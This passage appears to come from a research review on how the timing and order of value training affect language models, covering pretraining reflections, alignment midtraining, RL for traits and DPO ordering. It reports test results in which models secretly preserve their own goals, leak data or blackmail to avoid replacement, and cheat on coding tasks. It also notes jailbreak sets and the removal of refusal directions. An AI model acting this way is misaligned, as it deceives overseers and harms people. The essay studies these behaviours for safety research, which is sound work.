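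The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on the same reflections only in the final phase, when the learning rate was falling. This late model's input included the annotated documents a second time to give the reflections context, but this time training updated it only on the reflections. Both models therefore learned from the same set of tokens. A third model trained on the reflections throughout and then again at the end, and two comparison models never trained on them.

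All five models then went through the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the voice of the reflections. Minder and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- **Constitution following:** the model chose among four options, only one of which complied with the constitution.
- **Unfamiliar dilemmas:** the model chose between two actions in situations that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The AI Risk score measures how often a model picks a risky option, such as this deception.
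- **Jailbreaks:** researchers used eight sets of prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

The models that read reflections from the start followed the constitution best, with the largest advantage on a harder set of questions. They also chose risky options less often in the dilemmas. Reading the reflections only at the end had little effect on how well the model followed the constitution and didn't improve its AI Risk score. Minder and colleagues also ranked 16 values by how often each model favoured them. Truthfulness and justice came first for the models that started early, while all the others, including the one that read reflections only at the end, favoured learning and creativity.

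The result was the opposite for jailbreaks, which the late model resisted better than the model trained on the reflections only once, throughout pretraining. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the reflections strengthened the refusals the model learned in post-training. If so, a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests could wait until late in training, but one who wants it to make good decisions in new situations should start earlier.

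Starting early helped more in the larger of two experiments. The early model's lead over the late one on AI Risk was about 4 points in the smaller experiment, which used 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger one. The lead on the hard constitution questions grew from about 7 points to 14, while the leads on the full constitution test and on jailbreaks stayed about the same.

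This is encouraging for model raising, because a benefit that shrank with scale would be of little use to developers of much larger models. But two experiments are too few to establish a trend. The larger one used both a bigger model and more text, so we can't tell which mattered. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their results come from one combination of data, architecture and random seed.

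Another concern is that the late model was trained on all its reflections while the learning rate was falling, so each one may have changed the model less. The late reflections still improved resistance to jailbreaks, so the low rate can't have made them useless. But it could have mattered if changing a model's priorities takes larger adjustments than strengthening its refusals. Repeating the late condition with a higher learning rate would test this.

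In the smaller experiment, the researchers also varied how they wrote the reflections. Third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents did little to improve how well the model followed the constitution. Reflecting on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than reflecting on both kinds. These results support the essay's idea of a first-person narrator, and suggest that the narrator should also comment when nothing has gone wrong.

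### Connecting early values to the assistant

A pretrained model can continue text in the voice of a scientist, a villain or an angry customer. The reflections add another voice, and post-training has to make the assistant use it, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. To test its effect, they also ran post-training on the same questions with the original datasets' answers, which didn't use the reflective voice. The early model's extra benefit on AI Risk appeared only when the answers used that voice. Constitution following and resistance to jailbreaks depended on it much less.

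Teaching values early isn't enough by itself. A laboratory could spend a lot of money adding moral commentary to pretraining, then lose much of the benefit by post-training the assistant to speak in a different voice from the commentary's.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the assistant could express values it had seen only in pretraining. They chose an article of the constitution, removed every post-training conversation that cited it, and counted how often the finished assistant still cited it. Across five articles, the early model did so at an average of 21% of its usual rate. A model without reflections never did, because it had never read the article. Something therefore carried over from pretraining, but most of the citations depended on post-training examples, and citing an article is much easier than obeying it.

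In the models with an early start, values were harder to remove than refusals. Changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn destroyed every model's resistance to jailbreaks, and so did separately removing a direction in the activations that models use to refuse requests. After either change, the models with an early start still outscored the others on the constitution and the dilemmas.

In another test, the finished models trained on 60,000 examples of chemistry education. They all became worse at following the constitution and avoiding risky choices, though the models taught values early still did better than the others. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the models taught values early were not clearly more resistant. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training brought the rate back to about 2% and also restored the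 models' values.

Including safety examples in later training takes so little effort that the durability of a model's values may matter less to a developer who controls all of its training. Durability matters more when a developer releases a model's parameters, because people who fine-tune the model may not bother to include safety examples.

The experiment has two other limits. Minder and colleagues scored the constitution and dilemma tests by the probability a model assigned to each option, so they measured something closer to judgement than to conduct. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, and they say it is an open problem whether persona binding would survive it.

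### Stories about AI, inserted early or late

A model may also learn how to behave from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about machines turning against people could make a model behave that way when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was extra documents in which an AI faced a temptation and behaved well. For others, the extra documents showed an AI behaving badly.

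In one test question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own. An ordinary model chose the bad option on 45% of such questions. Training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate to 9%, and training on documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Tice and colleagues had written an average of more than 2,800 documents about well-behaved AI for each question, so the model had to some extent been trained for the test. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook, for which they had written no documents.

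The difference persisted after identical post-training. When a prompt reminded the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behavior more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

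They then varied when the good documents appeared. After post-training, a model that had read them throughout pretraining chose the bad option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had read them only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The first model had read about ten times as many of these documents, so starting early took much more text and lowered the rate by only 2 percentage points. Before post-training, late insertion had produced the larger change, as the recency effect would predict.

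This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' results, where late reflections had no effect on AI Risk. One possible reason is the learning rate. Tice and colleagues raised it again for midtraining, whereas it was falling during Minder and colleagues' late phase. But Tice and colleagues' latest insertion came after midtraining, so the learning rate can't fully explain the difference unless it was still high enough then.

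The tests also differed in difficulty. Tice and colleagues taught models with stories about AI facing temptation and tested them with questions on the same subject, while Minder and colleagues taught with comments on ordinary web pages and tested with dilemmas that the comments did not target. Late training may be enough when the lesson resembles the test, and an early start may help more when the model has to apply a principle to a new situation. In Minder and colleagues' study, the advantage of early training was largest on the harder tests, which fits this explanation, but nobody has compared the two kinds of lesson in the same models.

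In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging test of inserting documents late in training. The researchers used 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents to train copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One copy was trained on documents about good AI and another on documents about bad AI, while a third skipped this phase. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

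On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most tests with realistic conversations, the model that had read about good AI and the model that had read about bad AI behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model that had read neither. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

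On some tests, training on stories about bad AI led to better behavior than training on stories about good AI. OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may make a model better at recognizing ways an AI can go wrong, which could help it learn good behavior from later rewards. A model that chooses well in multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs may still not behave any better when given a task.

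OpenAI inserted the stories only late in training, and the researchers say the effects might last better through reinforcement learning if the stories were inserted earlier. They also used only one kind of document, so their result is a warning about these particular stories. Other methods of late training have done better.

### How late training can change values

Li and colleagues showed that training a model on text about a value can change what it learns from later examples. They took two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model and planned to teach both the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Somebody with these preferences might like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese.

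One copy of the model first trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. Both then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Models trained only on the documents showed the new preferences less strongly.

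Here one lesson clearly affects what a model learns from the next, as the premise of dependence requires. But Li and colleagues changed the content of the first lesson and kept the order fixed. A model that learned about cheese before reading the explanation might have ended up with the same values.

They also tried the method on higher-stakes behavior. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking private data or putting an employee in danger. They trained the model first on documents about why self-preservation shouldn't override good judgement, then on short conversations that showed the right attitude. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions for two versions of Qwen, a family of open models.

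| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone produced results close to these. In reply to an online commenter, Li and colleagues explained that they normally apply the method before a model has learned to be an assistant, but that the models in the email tests had already gone through post-training. These models therefore improved greatly after nearly all their training was over. The documents contained only 41 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in Olmo 3's midtraining.

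The documents may help less when a developer has plenty of example conversations. When trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both methods then brought harmful actions close to zero, so only a harder test could show which was better.

Explaining the reasons for rules helped too. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time, but the rate fell to 12% when the documents added more detailed rules and to 2% when they explained the values behind the original rules. This supports the argument, drawn from Kohlberg, for teaching reasons along with norms.

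Anthropic found much the same with Claude. Training on examples of the assistant avoiding a tempting but unethical action reduced the rate of such actions from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people facing dilemmas of their own, worked about as well. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic says such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

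Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar approach with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers first used documents about Gemini's traits, then conversations that demonstrated them, and found that the conversations taught the traits robustly.

It isn't clear why Anthropic's gains survived reinforcement learning when the effects of OpenAI's stories mostly disappeared. Anthropic's documents included explanations of the assistant's own principles, while OpenAI's stories were about other AIs. Anthropic's usual training also rewards harmless behavior, which OpenAI deliberately left out of its experiment. A value may last longer if later training keeps rewarding it, much as children's manners depend on whether their families still care about manners.

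### Rewarding good behavior at the end

Reinforcement learning can also teach values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used it to teach 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested these traits in fields such as health, law and education. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

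The model that trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a further experiment, the new conversations were all about health, but the model also improved on tests of deception and cheating at coding. However, it refused ordinary requests slightly more often, with the rate rising from 1.5% to 2.7%.

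Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, and found no significant improvement on their main tests. The model needed feedback on its conduct as well as exposure to difficult situations, much as young children do in Heyes's account.

The new behavior was also fairly hard to undo. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in other areas. They compared a model that had learned the traits with one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's score fell.

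| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After learning the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health advice | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's aims and behavior | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, but the damage spread much less in the one that had learned the traits. This suggests that values can last even if a model doesn't learn them early. However, the comparison doesn't show that the traits were responsible, because the other model hadn't gone through any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning on anything might make a model's behavior harder to change.

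The comparison for harmful prompts was fairer, since both models had by then done the same amount of reinforcement learning. When a prompt told the models to give careless medical guidance, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model that had learned the traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance, so the second model hadn't simply stopped following instructions.

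### Which later training weakens a value

Whether a value survives later training may depend on how closely that training relates to it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the concern that compassion for animals taught in midtraining could be lost during post-training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this with a Llama model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests with helpful answers and another on 5,000 coding problems.

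The original model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. The copy trained on helpful answers scored 35.7%. The copy trained on code scored 65.2%, which wasn't significantly different from the original's score. The pattern was similar in other languages, even though all the later training was in English.

This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation of why models forgot music. Programming probably uses few of the features involved in caring about animals, so training on it leaves them unchanged. General conversation uses many more of them. When somebody asks how to cook a lobster, a model that has learned to give short, agreeable answers may no longer mention that the animal might feel pain.

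Reinforcement learning did more damage. On 114 questions in several languages, the model scored 15.4% after reinforcement learning for helpfulness and 30.3% after reinforcement learning on code. The original model's English and non-English scores combine to about 44% on the same questions, so even training on code seems to have weakened the model's compassion in this case. The two versions of reinforcement learning also used different systems to score the model's answers, which may explain some of the gap.

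Seawell and colleagues didn't include a model that had never learned about compassion, so the lower scores may partly reflect a general decline in moral reasoning. The copy trained on helpful answers also scored lower than the original on a broader English test of moral reasoning (46.4% compared with 58.0%). Developers still have reason to test values again after later training, especially when that training covers everyday conversation.

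### What early teaching shares with childhood

In both pretraining experiments, the models that received lessons early continued to receive them until the end, as children usually do. Neither experiment included a model that had lessons early and then none. We therefore don't know whether early lessons have a special effect or whether models mainly benefit from training on values in many contexts over a long time. To test for a critical period for values, researchers would have to stop the early lessons and see whether the same lessons given later could replace them.

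Early training also differs from early childhood in which topics come first. Toddlers are taught not to bite long before they hear about tax fraud. Minder and colleagues' model could encounter a reflection on fraud, terrorism or medical ethics in its first hours of training, when it could barely form a sentence. The training of Sam and colleagues' delayed models came closer to a sheltered childhood, but it began with general knowledge from safe web pages rather than simple moral lessons.

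None of these experiments taught one value before another. Minder and colleagues' constitution covered all its principles from the beginning, and each reflection appeared wherever its document fell. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained all 15 traits together. The results offer some support for the premise of lasting effect, because the timing of the same reflections changed a model's later choices. But they give no reason to teach about harm before fairness, or fairness before honesty. The models trained on reflections from the start came to rank truthfulness and justice above other values without having learned either one first.

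## Teaching easy value lessons first, or one value before another

Post-training is a convenient stage for testing whether one value should be taught before another, because a developer can train two copies of a model on the same lessons in opposite orders without repeating pretraining. There is a mathematical argument that the order should make no difference under ideal conditions. If it holds, any effect of order must come from a departure from those conditions.

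### When order makes no difference

In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how much each source of training data contributes to a finished model. Doing this directly would take a separate training run for every combination of sources, or 511 runs for nine sources. They found a shortcut for DPO and similar methods, and proved that the order in which a model is trained on the sources doesn't matter if training is perfect.

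DPO uses a frozen model as a reference, usually a copy of the model before training. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The loss depends on how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen compared with that of the rejected one, with both changes measured from the reference. Tamine and colleagues studied a procedure that trains the model on one source at a time and replaces the reference with a copy of the current model at the start of each source.

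Suppose that a model trains on source A until the loss can't fall any further. For any prompt x and answer y, the new log-probability is:

log π_A(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + f_A(x,y) − c_A(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and f_A is the amount by which source A raises or lowers an answer. The correction c_A is the same for every answer to a prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the loss depends only on changes from the reference, f_A depends on the source and not on the model that training started from. Training on source B next therefore adds f_B:

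log π_AB(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + f_A(x,y) + f_B(x,y) − c_AB(x)

The sum is the same whichever source comes first, so both orders produce the same model. The argument works for any number of sources.

For example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem, and the model starts equally likely to answer honestly or to flatter. In source A, raters prefer the honest answer four times out of five. In source B, they prefer the flattering answer two times out of three. If the constant that scales DPO's updates is 1, perfect training on A multiplies the odds of an honest answer by four, and perfect training on B halves them.

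| Order | Start | After the first source | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 50% honest | 80% | 67% |
| B then A | 50% honest | 33% | 67% |

The model ends up giving honest answers 67% of the time whether B is taught first or second. When B is second, honest answers fall to that level from 80%, which can look like forgetting. A value can weaken during a later lesson even if the order of lessons makes no difference, so researchers have to compare the two finished models to find out whether it does.

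The result also depends on updating the reference model. If the original model remained the reference throughout, perfect training on the second source would erase the effect of the first. The share of honest answers would end at 33% if B came last and 80% if A came last. The recency effect could therefore be total or absent depending on this technical choice, which has no counterpart in raising a child.

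The proof assumes that a lowest possible loss exists and that each stage of training reaches it. With DPO, there is no lowest loss if raters always prefer the same answer, because the loss keeps falling as the model's preference for that answer grows stronger.

A more demanding assumption is that each source has a single best solution covering every possible prompt and answer. Real lessons leave gaps. Examples about hitting don't determine how a model should rank answers to a question about lying, so the model has to generalise, perhaps in a way that depends on what it has already learned. If learning about harm helped a model learn about honesty, we would expect to see this in how the model filled such gaps or how quickly it learned. The proof rules out both possibilities by assumption, so it can't refute the premise of dependence.

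Tamine and colleagues then checked how closely real training matches the ideal. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several scored answers each, and divided it into nine parts by the source of the prompts. For each prompt, they treated the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected. They trained four small models on three, six or all nine parts, in three orders, one of which was the reverse of another.

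On 512 new pairs of answers, they measured how strongly each model favoured the better answer and how much this differed between orders. They also repeated one order with three random seeds. Changing the order never made more than twice as much difference as changing the seed. These tests used IPO, a method similar to DPO whose loss has a minimum even when raters are unanimous. DPO gave similar results on the two models they tried it with.

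They also used their smallest model to compare sequential training with training on all the sources mixed together. The two resulting versions preferred different answers on only 1.3% of pairs when there were three sources and 3.0% when there were nine.

Order could still have a small effect. But the nine sources differed only in their prompts. The same scoring system determined the better answer in all of them, so they taught roughly the same idea of a good answer. Reordering them is therefore not much like teaching fairness before honesty.

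### Two values in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two different objectives, one after the other, and then repeated the experiment in the opposite order. They did this for four pairs of objectives. At the start of the second stage, they made the current model the reference, as the proof requires. However, training was far from perfect, since it made only one pass through each set of examples and updated only a small number of added parameters.

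The first pair came from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published with separate examples of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of new answer pairs on which training strengthened the model's preference for the better answer. 50% means no overall change from the original model.

| Order | Value tested | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | Harmless | 67.0% | 61.4% |
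| Harmless, then helpful | Helpful | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| Helpful, then harmless | Helpful | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Helpful, then harmless | Harmless | 41.1% | 59.7% |

Teaching either value first made the model worse at the other, and the second stage then undid part of the first, which Bhandari and colleagues describe as partial forgetting. Yet the two finished models were very similar. Harmlessness ended at 61.4% when it came first and 59.7% when it came second, while helpfulness ended at 55.4% and 57.8%. Roughly the same thing happened in the poem example, where the second lesson weakened the first but the order made no difference to the outcome.

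Each score comes from 1,000 pairs, so the choice of test questions alone gives it a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Bhandari and colleagues also used a single random seed and report no repeated runs. Differences of about 2 points could easily be noise.

The other three pairs also ended up much the same in either order:

| Pair | Objective | Final score when taught first | Final score when taught second |
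|---|---|---|---|
| Detail and coherence | Detail | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| | Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness, from another collection | Harmlessness | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| | Helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| Instruction-following and honesty | Instruction-following | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| | Honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Across the four pairs, six of the eight objectives scored higher when taught second. Over all eight, scores averaged about 1.3 points higher in second position. This fits a weak recency effect, but without repeated runs the evidence is only suggestive.

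The last pair is the most relevant to childhood because it includes honesty, and training on either objective raised the score on the other. Training on instruction-following alone raised the honesty score to 84.3%, slightly above the 82.4% reached by training on honesty itself. Training on honesty alone raised the instruction-following score to 85.8%, slightly above the 85.1% reached by direct training. The second stage improved both scores further in either order.

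Training on honesty and training on following instructions helped each other about equally. If one value built on the other, the help should run mainly in one direction, as it does from counting to algebra. A simpler explanation is that the two sets of examples taught nearly the same lesson. Both came from UltraFeedback, and an answer that scores well for honesty probably often scores well for following instructions too. The test also measured whether the model favoured the more honest of two prepared answers, which is closer to judging honesty than to telling the truth when a lie would be useful.

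How clear a lesson was seems to have mattered more than when it was taught. Harmlessness training on the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, brought the score above 95%, and later helpfulness training didn't reduce it. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to a much stronger signal, since many of the examples contrasted a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer.

They also tested whether values weaken because a later lesson pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. The updates for the two objectives were nearly at right angles in every experiment, so this doesn't seem to be the cause. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds. They trained 84 million parameters, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions will almost always be nearly at right angles.

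Average scores can also hide which preferences change. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the model's preference for the more helpful answer weakened most on the pairs of answers where it had been strongest. A developer who tested only borderline cases could miss this.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, tried to stop a second lesson from disturbing the first. Their method finds directions in the model's parameters that matter little to the first lesson, then confines the second lesson's updates to those directions. They trained a Llama-3 model on harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders, and measured how often its answers to harmful requests were harmless and how often a judge preferred its answers to ordinary requests.

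| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38% | 35.90% | 63.14% |
| Ordinary DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46% | 77.23% | 57.85% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.07% | 71.12% | 79.59% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.69% | 61.87% | 77.27% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to order because the average scores for the two orders are close. But the separate scores show a recency effect. The model scored 4.6 points higher on harmlessness when it learned harmlessness last, and 9.3 points higher on helpfulness when it learned helpfulness last. They give only one result for each order. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same model scores 69.93% on helpfulness instead of 71.12%, so a difference of about a point means little, though a difference of 9 points is harder to dismiss.

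It is unclear why order mattered more here than in the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues. Lin and colleagues trained on the examples three times instead of once, at twice the peak learning rate, which may have caused the second lesson to overwrite more of the first. They also tested answers the model wrote itself, which may reveal changes that a comparison of prepared answers misses.

Both experiments had slightly better overall results when harmlessness came before helpfulness. This may be because ending with harmlessness could reduce helpfulness, since a model that has just learned to refuse harmful requests may refuse too much or answer too cautiously. Children also protest at harm early, but the parallel with childhood is a weaker explanation because helpfulness is a different goal from fairness or honesty.

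### Forty values, from central to peripheral

Teaching a longer sequence of values takes more material than two sets of examples. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes a 2026 study in which Desiree Cho's team taught Anthropic's constitution to a pretrained model during midtraining. The model had 120 billion parameters, far more than the other models discussed here that were trained in different orders. The team generated 394 million tokens of documents about the constitution's values and mixed them with ordinary high-quality text. Some copies of the model were trained on the values in a set sequence, and others on all the values evenly mixed.

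To choose the sequence, the researchers extracted 40 values and their definitions from the constitution. They converted each definition into a list of numbers, using a program designed to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. They then calculated each value's average similarity to all the others, which they called its centrality. The researchers grouped the values into four clusters and taught the most central cluster first.

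| Order | Cluster | Examples | Average centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core ethical values | Being broadly ethical, avoiding harm, preserving autonomy | 0.632 |
| 2 | Identity, character and wellbeing | A stable identity, resilience | 0.598 |
| 3 | Safe operation and relationships | Following guidelines, accepting correction | 0.588 |
| 4 | Honesty and sound belief | Truthfulness, transparency, not manipulating people | 0.578 |

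This order is very different from the one in which children learn values. Centrality measures how closely a definition resembles the others, and a value can resemble many others without being easy to learn or necessary for learning them. "Broadly ethical" probably ranks high because it is so general, whereas a child starts with specific rules such as "do not bite". The order does put avoiding harm before honesty, but it gives fairness no cluster of its own and places psychological stability ahead of telling the truth. The last three clusters are so close in centrality that a different program for comparing definitions might have rearranged them.

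Cho's team tested the models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. At every stage, in a test where blackmail was possible, models trained on the documents chose it 17.5 to 18.7 percentage points less often than a comparison model. Teaching the values in sequence generally made no difference, and any effects were temporary. In the University of Oxford's summary, the presence of the material mattered more than its structure.

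The researchers are cautious about this result and think the effect of order needs more study. They compared their sequence with even mixing, so they can't tell whether the reverse sequence would have been worse. The clusters also overlapped. A document about a model that admits an error to protect a patient teaches about both harm and honesty, whatever its label. If many of the documents were like this, the models that learned the values in sequence were trained on examples of most of those values from the start.

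Later training may have removed some effects too. Just after midtraining, models trained on the documents also did better when a user pressured them or when values conflicted, but this advantage disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. A smaller benefit from ordering the same documents could have disappeared the same way. The experiment gives developers little reason to arrange a constitution from central to peripheral values, but it is a weak test of whether learning one value requires another.

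### Easy safety lessons first

Putting easy lessons before hard ones has produced clearer gains. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) developed Staged-Competence, a method that uses DPO to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They tested it on versions of three models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whose original safety training had been removed.

They first had to decide which lessons were easy. For each prompt, the untrained model wrote its own answer, and a program measured how closely this resembled the safe and unsafe answers in the training data:

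margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

An example with a large margin counts as easy, because the model already behaves roughly as it should. Kumar and colleagues sorted the examples from easy to hard and divided them into three equal groups. Within each group, they started training on the easiest examples and gradually added harder ones. After each group, they used the current model as the new reference.

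The method reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9% on three sets of harmful prompts unlike most of the training examples. The average success rate of five kinds of attack designed to get around a model's refusals fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. These averages cover three random seeds for each model. An earlier abstract of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reported reductions of 16% and 20%, compared with 13.6 and 16.5 percentage points in the later version.

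The improvement was greatest on subjects that the training had barely covered. Requests about malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, but the rate of harmful responses to them fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to apply a value in unfamiliar situations. The models remained about as capable as before and rarely refused harmless requests.

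Order is only one part of the method, however. Kumar and colleagues also tested simpler versions, and comparing them gives an estimate of how much each part contributes. The averages below are across the three models and three sets of prompts.

| Method | How it presents the examples | New reference between groups? | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random order | No | 23.5% |
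| Sequential | Fixed order, easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three groups, easy to hard, shuffled within each | Yes | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random draws from a pool that grows from easy to hard | No | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three groups, with a growing pool in each | Yes | 9.9% |

On its own, sorting the examples from easy to hard lowered the rate by 4.2 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method. On AdvBench, one of the three sets of prompts, sorting reduced the Llama model's rate from 15.6% to 8.5%, with little variation between seeds. The Qwen model's rate on the same prompts fell from 45.9% to 41.2%, but that difference could be chance, because standard DPO's results had a standard deviation of about 10 points across seeds.

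The growing pool seems to matter more, and it changes more than the order. An easy example enters the pool early, so training can use it many times, while the hardest examples enter just before the end. In the formula that Kumar and colleagues use, the share of examples in the pool grows roughly with the square root of the time spent training, so half of them are available after a quarter of the time. If the pool starts almost empty and training draws from it evenly, an example's expected use, relative to the average, is:

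expected use = 2 × (1 − d)

Here d is the example's place in the order, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The model uses an example at d = 0.1 about 1.8 times as often as the average example, and one at d = 0.9 about 0.2 times as often. The growing pool therefore changes the mixture of examples the model trains on as well as their order.

That mixture could explain much of the gain. Some of the hardest examples may be confusing or mislabeled, in which case using them less would help even if the examples came in random order. This fits the view of Wu's team that curricula help mainly by growing the training set.

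Wrong labels are a risk with this kind of data. Kumar and colleagues used an AI judge to check the two collections they built their training set from. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, because an answer only had to be safer than the alternative to be preferred. In HH-RLHF, it rated 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, and trained every method on these pairs, so the cleaning can't explain why Staged-Competence did better. Bhandari and colleagues drew their harmlessness lessons from the same two collections. They selected examples differently, but some of those lessons may still have taught something other than harmlessness.

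Updating the reference could also help for a reason that has little to do with difficulty. Tamine and colleagues prove that the effects of successive stages add up when the reference moves. If three groups of examples all teach a model to prefer safe answers, three stages could shift it as much as three times as far as one. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues find that their method separates safe from unsafe answers by a margin about 2.5 times as large as standard DPO's. But moving the reference can't be enough by itself, because Curri-DPO also does this and performed about the same as simple sorting. Moving the reference made a clear difference only when combined with the growing pool.

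To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to use each example equally often in every version and update the reference at the same points. They would also need a hard-to-easy version, which is not among the five methods in the table. If that version did as well as the easy-to-hard one, the benefit would come from grouping similar examples rather than from starting with easy ones.

Even if starting with easy examples helps, a developer couldn't identify those examples from the ages at which children learn norms. Kumar and colleagues define difficulty by how a particular model answers before training, so an example that is easy for one model may be hard for another. The closest human parallel is Berkowitz's finding that undergraduates developed most with a partner only slightly ahead of them. A tutor applying that finding would first ask what each student already understood, regardless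 of age.

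## An experiment that would test a childhood order in a model

No published experiment appears to teach a model about harm, fairness and honesty in the order children acquire them. The study that taught Anthropic's constitution in sequence went from central to peripheral values and found that order had little or no lasting effect. Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) came closest to a childhood curriculum in *CurLL*, with a synthetic corpus of 23.4 billion tokens covering more than 1,300 skills from educational frameworks for children up to about 10. They trained a small model on one year's material alone, on several years mixed together, and on the years in sequence. The sequences followed the children's ages, so they can't show whether a different order would have worked as well.

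What follows is therefore a proposal. Nobody has run this experiment, and its costs and error margins are estimates.

### Eight ways to teach the same lessons

The researchers would write equal amounts of material on harm, fairness and honesty, then teach the norms in separate blocks, using all six orders. That way they don't have to decide in advance which order is the childhood one, since the answer depends on whether one goes by what children notice, condemn or do. In the predictions below, "childhood order" means harm, then fairness, then honesty.

 

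Two more conditions serve as comparisons. In the shuffled condition, the model reads the same lessons evenly mixed. In the no-norms condition, it reads neutral text in place of the three blocks. Running each condition three times with different random seeds takes 24 runs in total.

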